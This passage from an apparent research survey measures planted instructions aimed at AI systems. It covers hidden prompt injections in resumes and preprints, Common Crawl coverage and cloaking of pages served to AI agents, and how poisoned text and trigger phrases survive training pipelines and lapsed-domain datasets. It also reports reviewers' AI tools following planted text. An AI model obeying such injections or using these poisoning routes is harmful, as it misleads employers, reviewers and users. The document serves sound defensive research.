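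Telemetry has some advantages over an archive. A scam page may be online for only a few days, or it may get its visitors from advertisements and have no links pointing to it for a crawler to follow. Security products can record such a page while it is live. Unit 42 also found instructions that a script assembles after the page has loaded, which a search of the stored HTML can miss. Kaspersky could search emails, which web archives mostly lack. The small number of clearly harmful instructions in archive scans is therefore no reason to dismiss the companies' cases.

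### Hidden text in job applications

The largest of these complete searches, reported in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), covered 196,682 resumes from the recruitment platform hireEZ. Of these, 83,277 dated from July 2024 to November 2025 and came from a product that matches applicants to jobs. The other 113,405 went back to July 2019 and came from employers' applicant-tracking systems.

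Their detector first looked for text that people could not see, based on its size, colour and how much it changed the image of the page. A language model then classified each hidden passage as a deliberate attempt to influence screening or an accident, such as leftover template text. The detector flagged 2,030 resumes, or about 1%.

More than 90% of these resumes had only hidden lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from a job advertisement, which might improve a candidate's score in an ordinary keyword search as well as with a language model. The rest had instructions for the AI system, usually to recommend the applicant. The published percentages imply about 140 resumes with instructions, or 0.07% of the total.

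Applicants hid keywords in resumes before employers screened them with language models. In the employers' systems, the detector flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of resumes from 2019 to 2023. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned of the practice. The estimated number of such resumes in the matching product kept rising because total applications grew. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* describes the activity as rapidly expanding, which fits the rising number of such resumes but not their recent share.

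Zhang and colleagues call the 1% figure a conservative lower bound, but their checks don't establish this. They ran a second detector, which compares an image of each page with its extracted text, on 62,029 resumes from the matching product. They then checked some of the results by hand.

| Flagged by | Resumes | Read by hand | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| First detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
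| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Scaling up from these samples gives about 724 genuine cases. The first detector, which produced the 1% figure, flagged 793, or about 10% more. Any further cases must be among the resumes that neither detector flagged. A check of 100 of those found none, but by the rule of three, there could still be up to about 1,800. The true share could therefore be well above 1%, or slightly below it.

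Tools that look for explicit instructions would have missed most of this text. Zhang and colleagues tested three existing prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 resumes, 100 of which had hidden text. One detector found only 5 of the 100 and another found only 7. The third found 87, but it also flagged about 97% of the clean resumes. Web scans that search for typical injection phrases would miss most text of this kind too.

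### Hidden instructions in academic papers

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions in preprints, papers posted online before or during peer review, in case a reviewer gave the paper to an AI system. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) used targeted web searches and found 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv, but none on four other servers. Ten asked only for a positive review. Several used the same wording, which Lin takes as a sign that authors were copying one another.

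Lin calls the count "a lower bound, not an incidence estimate". A few searches for known phrases do not cover a whole server, and authors can remove the text before they post a paper publicly.

Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, searched all 3,257 papers accepted by the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Murray's tool looks for passages that resemble any of ten typical phrases. It then runs text-recognition software on an image of that part of the page and checks whether any of the passage is missing. The tool raised three alarms, all false.

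By the rule of three, this puts the upper limit for such text at about 0.09% of papers, if the tool misses nothing. The organisers had earlier found hidden prompts in accepted papers, so either the authors had removed them from the final versions or the tool missed them. In a separate test, the tool detected the hidden prompts in all 113 documents that contained them. But Murray had collected most of these documents by searching for well-known phrases, so the test gives little evidence of how well the tool detects unusual wordings. A search of final versions also can't show how many submissions had hidden instructions when reviewers read them.

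Some hidden text in papers comes from conference organisers rather than authors. The Transmitter (2026) reports that the organisers of ICML 2026 put hidden prompts in every submission to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. ICML's 2025 policy, quoted by Willison (2025), treats hidden requests for a good review as misconduct but accepts hidden text that detects AI reviewers. A count of hidden prompts in papers has to separate these two uses.

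The organisers identified hundreds of reviewers this way. This is better evidence that planted text can work outside a laboratory than anything in the security companies' reports, because the reviewers chose their own AI tools and used them for real work. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many other reviewers used AI without being caught.

### Why the rates exceed those of the open web

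| Collection | Size | What counts | Found | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resumes (Zhang and colleagues) | 196,682 | Any hidden text meant to influence screening | 2,030 | 10,300 |
| Resumes (Zhang and colleagues) | 196,682 | Hidden instructions | About 140 | 700 |
| Accepted ICML 2025 papers (Murray) | 3,257 | Hidden instructions | 0 | Up to 920 |
| Common Crawl hosts (Khodayari and colleagues) | 24.8 million | Instructions, hidden or visible | 285 | 11 |

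Instructions are about 60 times as common per resume as per host. Hosts are a fairer comparison than pages because a resume normally reflects one person's decision, while a template can repeat one decision across many pages. The detectors were very different, so the ratio is only rough.

Incentives are the most likely reason for such a large gap. Applicants can expect software to screen their resumes, know what result they want, and get the full benefit if the text works. Most site owners can't tell whether an AI system will read a particular page, and gain little if it follows planted text. The preprints fit this explanation too. All 18 were on a server that computer scientists use heavily, and some reviewers in that field were known to use AI, although Lin notes that technical knowledge could also explain the concentration. The absence of cases among the accepted ICML papers is only weak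 evidence against the explanation, because at the resume rate Murray would have expected about two cases and would have found none about one time in ten.

Kaspersky found clients on freelance marketplaces adding traps to job posts to expose automated bids, and Khodayari and colleagues confirmed instructions planted by employers and other contributors. Neither reports how many listings were searched, so neither shows what share of a marketplace's listings contain such text. Khodayari and colleagues also found instructions in comments and forum posts, again without reporting how many were searched.

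### How often agents meet planted text

None of the four security companies reports what share of the pages fetched by deployed agents contain planted instructions. Google and Khodayari and colleagues don't report it either. Zscaler's tests measured what an agent did once it had such a page, not how often agents reach one.

Resume screening data come closest to measuring how often models receive planted text, because the software has to process whatever applicants submit. In the sample from hireEZ's matching product, about 1.2% of resumes had hidden text and about 0.1% had hidden instructions. If the sample was representative and the software passed the hidden text to the screening models, they received it at roughly those rates. The rates would not apply to a browsing agent, which chooses its pages. Zhang and colleagues had no records of hiring decisions, so they could not tell whether the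 hidden text helped anyone get a job.

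## What crawlers miss and what sites hide from them

A scan of a web archive misses pages that the crawler didn't choose, couldn't reach or skipped at the site's request. Other pages are archived in a version that differs from the one a person or an AI agent would receive. Researchers call it cloaking when a site serves different content to different visitors. Both problems affect how well the rates that Khodayari and colleagues measured in Common Crawl, about 8 pages per million and 11 hosts per million, apply beyond the archive.

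### How Common Crawl chooses its pages

Common Crawl has addresses for far more pages than it collects. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, describes how it selects pages, drawing on interviews with the foundation's director and its main crawl engineer. In August 2023, Common Crawl's database listed 25 billion addresses, but a monthly crawl stopped at about 3 billion. The director said a crawl ten times as large would contain more junk because it would have to include lower-ranked pages.

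The ranking uses *harmonic centrality*, which measures how close a domain is to all others when one travels along links:

H(x) = sum of 1/d(y, x) over all other domains y.

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from domain y to domain x. If no path exists, y adds nothing, so a domain that no other domain links to scores zero. A domain with direct links from 3 others, and with 10 more domains two links away, scores 3 + 10/2 = 8.

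Each page inherits its domain's score. Common Crawl then raises the priority of pages that are new or that it hasn't visited for some time, and takes pages in order of priority until it fills the month's quota. High-scoring domains are more likely to appear in a crawl, and with more of their pages, but even Wikipedia is only partly included.

This method probably undercounts planted text on isolated sites, such as scam pages that nobody links to. A comment on a well-known forum is more likely to be collected because the forum has a high harmonic centrality score, although the crawl may take other pages of the forum instead. Common Crawl's staff consider harmonic centrality more resistant to spam than other measures, and they intervene by hand when the crawler gets stuck in networks of junk domains. This presumably removes many pages that agents would seldom visit, and perhaps some planted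 text with them.

Consecutive crawls also overlap. The engineer told Baack that about half of each month's addresses had been in an earlier crawl. By August 2026 the share was about two thirds, according to Common Crawl's figures. Searching a second month therefore adds much less new material than its size suggests.

Language could push an estimate the other way. Common Crawl's machines are in the United States, and sites with several languages often send them the English version, so a search for English phrases might find more in the archive than on the web as a whole. But the effect may be small. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared a sample of one billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the archive with the million most visited websites. The mix of languages and topics was similar, except that the archive had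 more German pages and less adult content.

The Common Crawl Foundation publishes page, host and language counts for every crawl. These establish the archive's size, but *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) points out that they don't model what the crawl is sampling, so the archive's relation to the rest of the web is harder to establish. Paris and colleagues suggest trying their coverage method on Common Crawl next. Their 46% figure for German university sites can't simply be applied to Common Crawl, because crawling one country's academic sites is a very different task.

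*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses Common Crawl despite calling its coverage "neither complete nor uniform." Common Crawl's index lists every page in a crawl, so researchers can draw samples with known probabilities, which other public collections don't allow. The archive also goes back far enough to test a detector on pages from before ChatGPT.

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) examined whether Common Crawl collects a larger share of pages from hosts with better text. It does not. In six crawls from 2021 to 2024, the correlation between the share of a host's pages in the crawl and the measured quality of its text was between −0.06 and −0.15. Nobody seems to have measured whether Common Crawl collects more or less from hosts with planted text.

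### How much of a country's web the archive contains

National domain registries know how many domains exist, so their totals provide an outside check on crawl coverage. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) compared the domains in Common Crawl's July to September 2026 crawls with the registry totals for five countries. The crawls contained 13.4% of registered German domains, 18.3% of Hungarian, 22.7% of Czech and 23.7% of Slovak ones. Coverage of Polish domains reached 31.0%, but only after Lawenda added nine earlier crawls and domains found by following links.

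Many registered domains have no working site, so these percentages could exaggerate the gap. Slovakia's registry publishes its full list of domains, so Lawenda could check this. Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from 493,505 and tried to visit those that weren't in Common Crawl. Three quarters of the missing domains responded. Only 26% of all reachable sites in the sample were in the three crawls.

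A rate measured from the archive therefore describes about a quarter of Slovak sites. The true national rate would be about 1.7 times the archive's if planted text were twice as common on the other three quarters, and about 0.6 times if it were half as common. Even a scan of the whole archive wouldn't show which case is true.

Lists of popular sites have a larger known bias. In *You Get What You Sample* (2026), Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino measured common security problems, such as missing protective headers and faulty encryption settings, on 500,000 domains from the Tranco popularity list and 24.8 million Common Crawl hosts. Rates in random Tranco samples differed from those in Common Crawl by up to 19.6 percentage points and were on average 30% lower. Larger samples didn't help, because they came from the same list. Tranco samples would probably undercount planted instructions too, since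 Khodayari and colleagues found them mostly on obscure domains. But the comparison uses Common Crawl as the reference, so it can't show what Common Crawl itself misses.

### Sites that refuse the crawler

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt files, and more sites now use them to refuse AI companies and Common Crawl. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) traced this change through old copies of the files from 14,000 domains. They weighted each domain by how much text it had contributed to the training collections C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The share of text from domains that fully refused at least one major AI or archiving crawler rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024.

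The restricted share was much higher among the largest sources, between 20% and 33%, up from less than 3% a year earlier. News sites, forums and social media accounted for most of the rise. Few of these sites singled out Common Crawl. Among the largest C4 domains, those that refused Common Crawl's crawler held 13.3% of the text, while those that refused OpenAI's held 25.9%.

Counting sites instead of text gives lower figures. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fetched robots.txt from the million most visited websites in September 2025 and found that 9.5% refused CCBot. Popular sites refused more often. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% refused GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 10.6% of the full million.

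Reputable news sites are also more likely to refuse AI crawlers than unreliable ones. Of the news outlets that a media-rating service rated highly factual, 55.4% refused GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of the least factual. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites keep updating their refusals as new AI crawlers appear, while misinformation sites mostly don't. By Lawenda's account of that study, 60.0% of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. *Infini-News* (2026), which made 1.3 billion articles from Common Crawl's separate news archive searchable, warns that material from late 2023 onwards may underrepresent outlets that block CCBot. The collection also lacks paywalled articles.

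These refusals could raise or lower the measured rate of AI-directed text. If careless or dishonest sites carry more planted text, losing the reputable ones raises the rate in the archive. But owners who refuse crawlers also seem more likely to write protective notices to AI systems, and those notices are missing from the archive along with their sites.

Lawenda measured the second effect for a related signal, machine-readable opt-outs from AI training. The table shows reachable sites in the Slovak sample.

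| | In Common Crawl | Not in Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable sites | 2,010 | 5,777 |
| Any opt-out from AI training | 2.94% | 4.78% |
| Opt-out that names CCBot | 0.35% | 2.75% |
| Opt-out that doesn't name CCBot | 2.59% | 2.03% |

The opt-out rate was 2.94% among sites in Common Crawl and 4.30% across the whole sample, so an estimate from the archive alone would have been about a third too low. The difference comes from sites that refuse CCBot. Other opt-outs were about as common outside the archive as inside it, which is some evidence that the archive can give fair estimates for signals unrelated to blocking. The sample was far too small to test this for planted instructions, because at 11 hosts per million, 7,787 sites would probably include none.

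Many of these refusals come from ready-made files rather than individual decisions. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, offers its customers a robots.txt that refuses CCBot and other crawlers. In the Slovak sample, 47 sites opted out through this file, and 46 of them were missing from Common Crawl. A change to one such product could remove thousands of sites from later crawls.

A platform could add text to thousands of sites at once. Lawenda found that the e-commerce platform Shoptet began adding an opt-out to its shops' files between August and September 2026. One template now produces 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list. Two scans a few months apart would have shown a surge in protective signals, although hardly any shop owners had made the change themselves.

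### Logged-in pages and scripts

Common Crawl has no accounts on the sites it visits, so it doesn't collect private messages, social media feeds or customer portals. Facebook and other large platforms had blocked it long before the dispute over AI training. Khodayari and colleagues note that their results may underrepresent these places, where agents often work on personal tasks. It is unclear whether planted text is more or less common there than on the pages Common Crawl collects. Strangers can reach other people's agents on these platforms without running a website, which should make planting easier. But platforms also moderate what their users post, and none of the archive scans measures how much planted text this removes.

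Crawlers can also miss text that scripts load. Many pages arrive nearly empty, and scripts then fetch the comments, listings or articles. Common Crawl saves what the server first sends and doesn't run the scripts. Ahmad, Dar and colleagues (2020), in *Apophanies or Epiphanies?*, compared different kinds of crawler and concluded that the choice strongly affects what researchers learn about the web. In 2019, more than 95% of the 100,000 most popular sites used scripts, which simple download tools can't run. Most of those sites still send plenty of text without them, so a simple crawler misses much less than 95% of the text.

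How much this loss matters depends on the AI system. An agent that uses a full browser loads script-generated text, including advertisements, that a static archive lacks, so the archive's count is too low for that agent. The archive is a fair guide for a tool that downloads the page and extracts the text, because the tool misses the same material as Common Crawl.

### Crawlers compared with each other and with people

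Even a crawler that runs scripts may not receive the page a person would. Many sites use bot detection, software that tries to recognise automated visitors and may block them. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular sites on the Tranco list using automated versions of the browsers Chromium and Firefox, each with and without a visible window.

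Headless Chromium was refused by 15.2% of sites, and the other three browser set-ups by about 7%. The researchers attributed the refusals on 82% of the affected sites to bot detection, and the rest to causes such as regional restrictions. Whether a site refused a browser depended far more on the company that delivered the site than on the site's popularity. Of the sites behind Cloudflare, 37% refused at least one of the four set-ups, compared with 26% of those behind Akamai.

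A site that refuses a crawler often sends it a substitute page, such as a notice or a puzzle to solve. If a study counts that page, it records the site as free of planted text without having seen the site's content, which lowers the measured rate. Readers usually can't check for this. Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 studies based on automated browsing and found that 83% didn't discuss blocking and only 5% reported how often it happened.

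Crawler tests that stop at the home page miss many of the refusals on later pages. Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Landing Page*, ran several crawlers on 2,000 popular sites. Some followed fixed rules, and others were AI agents, in which a language model decided where to click. Between 5% and 8% of each crawler's first-page requests failed. On sites where each crawler had reached at least six pages, the refusal rate for standard automated Chromium rose from 0.2% on the first page to 10.4% on the next five, but the rate for the AI agents didn't rise.

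The researchers also recruited 26 people to browse some of the same sites, and on inner pages these volunteers met refusals at most 0.4% of the time. The sites therefore treated the agents more like people than like an ordinary crawler. A modified automation tool without a language model also avoided most of the refusals, so the language model was not the reason. Still, a conventional crawl can miss inner pages that agents reach without difficulty.

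Sakib and colleagues then counted the tracking organisations that agents and an ordinary crawler encountered on identical pages. The agents recorded 1.5 to 1.7 times as many as the crawler, partly because agents click on things. When a banner asked for consent to tracking, the one agent whose clicks the team logged explicitly accepted 201 times and rejected once. In the ten seconds after a confirmed consent click, scripts arrived from an average of 9.2 new outside domains, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click.

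The agents also found 82% to 87% of the trackers that the volunteers had encountered, while the rule-based crawlers found 58% to 68%. However, about half of what the agents recorded never appeared in the volunteers' visits, partly because the agents stayed on pages longer. The volunteers typically stayed for about 7 seconds, and when the researchers cut one agent's records to that length, its surplus disappeared.

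Earlier comparisons disagree about whether crawlers see too much or too little. *The Representativeness of Automated Web Crawls as a Surrogate for Human Browsing*, published in 2020, compared crawls with data from more than 50,000 volunteer Firefox users. Crawlers tended to encounter more activity from outside companies than people did on the same domains. Sakib and colleagues cite a later study with the opposite result. Its crawl missed browser fingerprinting, a method of recognising visitors, on 45% of the sites where people had encountered it. The two studies measured different things, and crawlers that start afresh on every page differ from people who are logged in and have already answered the consent banner.

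In *Towards Realistic and Reproducible Web Crawl Measurements*, Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues also examined the assumption that automated crawls show what typical users experience. According to Gundelach and colleagues, the study found that a crawler's configuration and sites' defences changed the advertising and tracking domains the crawler encountered by up to 19%.

All of these comparisons concern trackers, not instructions to AI systems. Text planted in the body of an article should reach most visitors who get the page, whereas text inside an advertisement might appear only after the visitor clicks the consent banner. The studies show that what a site serves can differ greatly between visitors, but they don't provide a factor for correcting a count of AI-directed text.

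### Requesting one page under several identities

Cloaking is harder to notice than a refusal, because the crawler receives an ordinary page and no sign that other visitors receive a different one. Researchers detect it by requesting the same page as different kinds of visitor and comparing the copies.

Pages also change by themselves, as news, prices and advertisements do, so a simple comparison would flag a large part of the web. Baoning Wu and Brian Davison dealt with this in *Cloaking and Redirection* (2005) by using three copies. Two come from requests as a search crawler, and the third from a request as a browser. The difference between the two crawler copies shows how much the page varies for one kind of visitor:

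excess difference = D(browser, crawler) − D(crawler, crawler),

where D is a measure such as the number of words found in only one of the two copies. Suppose the crawler copies differ by 12 words. A browser copy that differs from them by 15 words is unremarkable, but one that differs by 400 needs an explanation.

Wu and Davison estimated that 3% of pages in one collection and 9% in another served crawlers and browsers different content. They read a sample of the suspicious pages from the second collection, and only about a third seemed designed to manipulate search rankings, which would be roughly 3% of that collection. Counting every difference as manipulation would therefore have overstated it about threefold.

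Later researchers looked where they expected abuse. In *Cloak and Dagger* (2011), David Wang, Stefan Savage and Geoffrey Voelker followed search results for popular terms and pharmaceutical products over five months, requesting the pages both as a crawler and as a browser. They found that cloaked pages could stay in popular search engines' results for several days and stayed online for longer. A single paired request therefore catches only the sites that are cloaking at that moment.

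Luca Invernizzi and colleagues at Google automated the comparison in *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), using a range of browser and network profiles. On 94,946 labelled addresses, their classifier was right 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 0.9% of legitimate pages. They then applied it to 135,577 addresses from Google's search results and advertisements for high-risk subjects such as luxury goods and weight-loss products. About 11.7% of the search results and 4.9% of the advertisements showed Google's crawler something different from what they showed users.

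When cloaking is that common, a false-alarm rate of 0.9% has a limited effect on the results, but at the same rate false alarms would far outnumber real cases of anything as rare as the instructions in Common Crawl.

Phishers have a strong motive to hide their sites from security scanners. *CrawlPhish* (2021) examined 112,005 known phishing sites over 14 months, looking for scripts that run in the visitor's browser and control whether the fraudulent page appears. The share of sites with such scripts rose from 23.3% to 33.7%. Because all of these sites had already been detected, the sample may omit the best-hidden ones, and the true share could be higher.

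These rates, between 3% and 34%, come from different kinds of samples (general pages, risky searches and confirmed fraud), so they don't form a trend. They are higher where the sample contains more abuse. They also depend on which visitor identities the researchers tried. A site that reacts to something else about its visitors will show no sign of deception in any of the copies collected.

People who plant text for AI systems have less need for cloaking than these fraudsters. A search spammer has to show the crawler one page and the customer another, but an instruction to an AI system can sit in a part of the page that browsers don't display, so the site can serve every visitor the same page. Cloaking would mainly hide the text from researchers and security companies.

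### What sites send to AI visitors

Some servers already distinguish AI systems from people. In the scan of response headers for Signals Corps, Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified its visitor as an AI bot. Of these, 136 had classified Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, as one. CCBot is easy to recognize because it includes its name in each request. The count of 139 is a minimum, because a server can classify visitors without reporting the result in a header.

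Andrews points out that a site must sort visitors before it can serve them different pages, but sorting isn't evidence that these sites do so. Many probably use the label to count visits or limit traffic. Similarly, in crawls by Sakib and colleagues, invisible bot checks appeared on 17% to 24% of the pages that AI agents visited and on 2% to 11% of the same pages when ordinary crawlers visited them, yet sites refused the agents less often.

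Khodayari and colleagues may have encountered sites that show crawlers different content. When they reloaded pages in January 2026, 1,583 instructions had disappeared from 1,243 pages on 95 hosts. The researchers call these cases ambiguous. The owners may have deleted the text, for example by closing a job advertisement, or the sites may have sent the researchers' automated browser a different version of the page.

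To check whether instructions had been deleted or hidden, the team loaded pages again in a normal browser window and inspected them by hand. This would expose a site that treats automated browsers differently from people, but not one that shows the instruction only to crawlers that identify themselves. Both the automated and manual reloads came from browsers, while most of the original copies came from CCBot or internet scanners. Deletion still seems the better explanation for most cases, since listings and forms change often. Settling the question would require requesting each page as a crawler and as a browser at the same time.

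Researchers have shown that a web page can give AI agents different text from what people see. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that a search of Common Crawl would miss a site that targeted particular agents this way. They also note that publishers have begun using similar methods to keep content from automated readers, though few do so yet.

A site that serves different text to different visitors is not always hostile. A publisher may send suspected scrapers decoy pages to waste their time, and a software company may offer agents a version of its documentation without menus and styling. A paired-request study would flag both, and researchers would have to read the differing text to find out whether any of it was an instruction, much as Wu and Davison had to read their suspicious pages.

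There appears to be no published figure, from 2026 or earlier, for the share of websites that serve AI agents different text from what people receive, or the share that do so to plant instructions. The older cloaking rates don't estimate either share, since they concern search engines and scams. The counts from Common Crawl don't give an upper limit either, because the archive holds only one version of each page.

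The missing figure matters most for agents that fetch live pages. Their operators often use separate names for crawlers that collect training data and tools that open a page at a user's request, and sites treat the two differently. In the survey by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 9.5% of the top million sites refused CCBot, but only 6.5% refused the tool that ChatGPT uses to open pages for its users. At least 3% of the sites therefore refused CCBot but allowed ChatGPT's tool. Planted text on those sites can reach a user's assistant without appearing in a scan of the archive.

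Common Crawl's archive is the right place to measure what could reach models trained on it, because only text that CCBot received can enter their training data that way. This includes text that a site shows to CCBot but hides from people. Companies that run their own crawlers may collect different text, because a site can serve different content to each crawler.

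## Tracing planted text through a training pipeline

Developers discard most of Common Crawl's text before they train a model, so the number of archived pages with planted text is a poor guide to how much of that text ends up in a training corpus. Researchers have estimated how much gets through by running simulated planted text through developers' extraction and filtering steps. They have also trained models on known amounts of planted text to find how much is needed to change a model's behaviour.

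### From archive to corpus

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on a family of open language models, describes these steps in unusual detail. The developers took most of their corpus, Dolma 3, from 104 crawls by Common Crawl, the last of which ended in December 2024.

| Stage | Web documents left | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from the crawls | 252.6 billion | 100% |
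| After filters for address, length, repetition, spam and language | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| After removing near-copies and repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| Used in the main training mix | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

Each step affects some kinds of planted text more than others. Extraction drops response headers, which held about half of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed. Blocklists of spam addresses may remove some scam pages, and the language filter keeps only English. Removing duplicates most affects text that stays online for years, because successive crawls may store the same page dozens of times but the corpus may keep only one copy.

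The last step can also increase the amount of planted text a model is trained on. The developers sorted the remaining web documents into 24 topics and 20 quality levels and repeated some of the better ones during training, so planted text on a well-written page could appear several times.

So no single factor converts a page count into a corpus count. Multiplying the 8 pages per million that Khodayari and colleagues found by 1.2% would work only if affected pages survive as often as average pages, which no published study seems to have tested.

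The factor also differs between corpora. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an earlier corpus in the same series, reports that the language filter alone removed about 62% of web pages by size. *FineWeb-zhtw* (2024) describes a Traditional Chinese corpus that kept about 0.5% of its original Common Crawl data. That figure counts pages in other languages as removed, so it doesn't mean the quality filters were much stricter.

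### Following simulated comments

The inclusion probability that Graf and colleagues estimated for public comments comes from a method called HALFLIFE, which multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text is extracted) × P(page passes the filters).

The second and third figures are shares of the cases that passed the previous stage, so multiplying the figures is valid even if the stages are related.

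To estimate the first probability, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for signs of comment systems. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages, or about 6,200.

The researchers measured how often planted comments survive text extraction without posting anything on real websites. They replaced existing comments in archived web pages with their own short texts, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the extraction software that Dolma 3's developers had used, and 71.9% of the inserted comments appeared in its output.

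The third probability came from running the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters. Rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, English-language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest. Together, the filters kept about 5.5% of the extracted pages.

The estimated probability is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Of a million crawled pages, 34,000 would have comments. If someone had planted text in all of those comment sections, extraction would preserve it on about 24,400 pages, and about 1,340 of those would pass the filters. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference, but the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

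The filters removed most pages for reasons unrelated to the inserted text. They passed 5.5% of pages with the inserted text and 7.2% with the original comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. These filters evaluate each document as a whole and do not separate an article from the comments below it.

Graf and colleagues also applied a filter for duplicate documents, which made no difference. But their sample came from one crawl, so it contained few of the copies that build up over 104 crawls. The developers of Dolma 3 removed two thirds of their filtered documents as exact copies. Deduplication would therefore probably reduce the number of surviving pages with planted text, although one copy of each could remain.

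### The comparison with Wikipedia

Graf and colleagues argue that 0.13% is not negligible by comparing it with Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. They conclude that planted comments could affect more data than all of Wikipedia provides. However, the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of documents after filtering, in the pool from which the developers drew their training mix. In the mix itself, according to *Olmo 3*, Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied about 0.11% of documents and 0.04% of tokens.

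The comment figure is larger when both figures are put on the same basis. If the filters kept 5.5% of all pages, a million crawled pages would leave about 55,000 documents, and the 1,340 with planted text would be 2.4% of them. The share of tokens would be smaller because only a small part of each document is planted. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, while the average web document in the Dolma 3 pool has about 840. Planted text would then make up roughly 0.14% of the tokens, still more than three times Wikipedia's share.

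But these figures all assume that someone has planted text on every crawled page with comments. If only one such page in 10,000 had planted text, the 0.13% would fall to 0.13 pages per million. The real share is unknown, and HALFLIFE does not estimate it.

HALFLIFE therefore estimates only what could enter a corpus. Dolma 3 ends a year before the crawl that supplied the sample, so it could not contain the pages in the form that Graf and colleagues analysed. Finding out what has already entered a corpus requires searching the finished corpus.

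### How far to trust the estimate

The 3.4% is the least certain of the three probabilities. It covers pages that show comments, including some that would not accept a new one. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that it could be too high because archived pages don't reveal protections on a site's server. They report in an appendix that only about 23% of pages with comments accept them from people without an account. Applying that share would lower the inclusion probability from 0.13% to 0.03% for anyone without accounts. Moderators may also delete a comment before a crawler sees it.

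The same appendix lists 372,883 pages with comments in 100 archive files, but the main text describes a search of only 181,857 pages in 200 files of the same crawl. The two sets of numbers cannot describe the same search, so the count itself is in doubt. If the appendix is right, the true share of pages with comments could be well above 3.4%.

The estimate also begins with pages that Common Crawl has already collected. Someone who adds a comment to a live page can't know whether the crawler will visit it again, so the chance is lower for an arbitrary page on the web. The filtering results come from a single pipeline, and Graf and colleagues point out that AI companies may crawl and filter differently, which could raise or lower the result.

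They suggest several defences. Extraction software could recognise comments and drop them or filter them separately. Developers could give less weight to pages that let anyone post, or compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added visitor text with more suspicion. Website owners could require accounts, limit how quickly people post, and moderate more actively. Dropping all comments would be simplest, but it would also remove a lot of useful discussion.

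### Advertisements and rewriting

Outsiders can also put text on other people's pages through advertisements, but Graf and colleagues found that automatically placed ones do not get into text corpora. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in the same crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisements load through scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run. Most of the rest were signals that the software could not classify, and a few were image banners.

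The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that runs scripts. Most slots now contained an advertisement, but about three quarters of the slots loaded it in a separate frame that the surrounding page cannot read. Another 5.6% of slots had text in the page itself. About two thirds of that text was topic links that Google generates when it has no advertisement to show, and the rest was stray program code. They found no text written by an advertiser.

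The null result is convincing for advertisements that networks place automatically, because it follows from how the networks deliver them and not just from a small sample. The researchers excluded sponsored articles and advertisements that publishers add to their own pages, because the publisher decides what appears, so the result does not cover them.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in better prose. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds of it into documents that had passed all the filters, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the documents. They used between 257 and 310 documents for each kind.

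Claims that one company was better than another survived rewriting in 65% of documents, while strings of random characters and word-for-word repetitions survived in only about 1%. In the remaining test, a harmful answer usually survived, but the unusual phrase meant to trigger it later survived in only 7% of documents. Rewriting therefore seems to defend well against text that depends on an exact string, but poorly against ordinary false claims. Rewriting the whole corpus would still lower the inclusion probability for claims from 0.13% to about 0.09%.

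### Lapsed domains and encyclopedia snapshots

In 2022 and 2023, Carlini and colleagues measured two other ways to plant content in training data. One affects datasets that list web addresses instead of storing files. Each user of such a dataset has to download the contents again, so anyone who registers a listed domain after it lapses can decide what those users receive.

The researchers looked up every domain in ten image datasets. The share of images on lapsed domains ranged from 0.29% in a dataset published in 2022 to 6.5% in one from 2010. Older datasets generally had a larger share, but even a new one can contain lapsed domains. One took nearly a year to collect, and some of its domains had lapsed by the day it came out. Three datasets that appeared in 2023 had between 0.09% and 0.24% of their images on lapsed domains.

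Carlini and colleagues registered some of the lapsed domains and logged incoming requests to find out whether people still downloaded the older datasets. The researchers returned only error messages, and they counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious domain owner could have altered.

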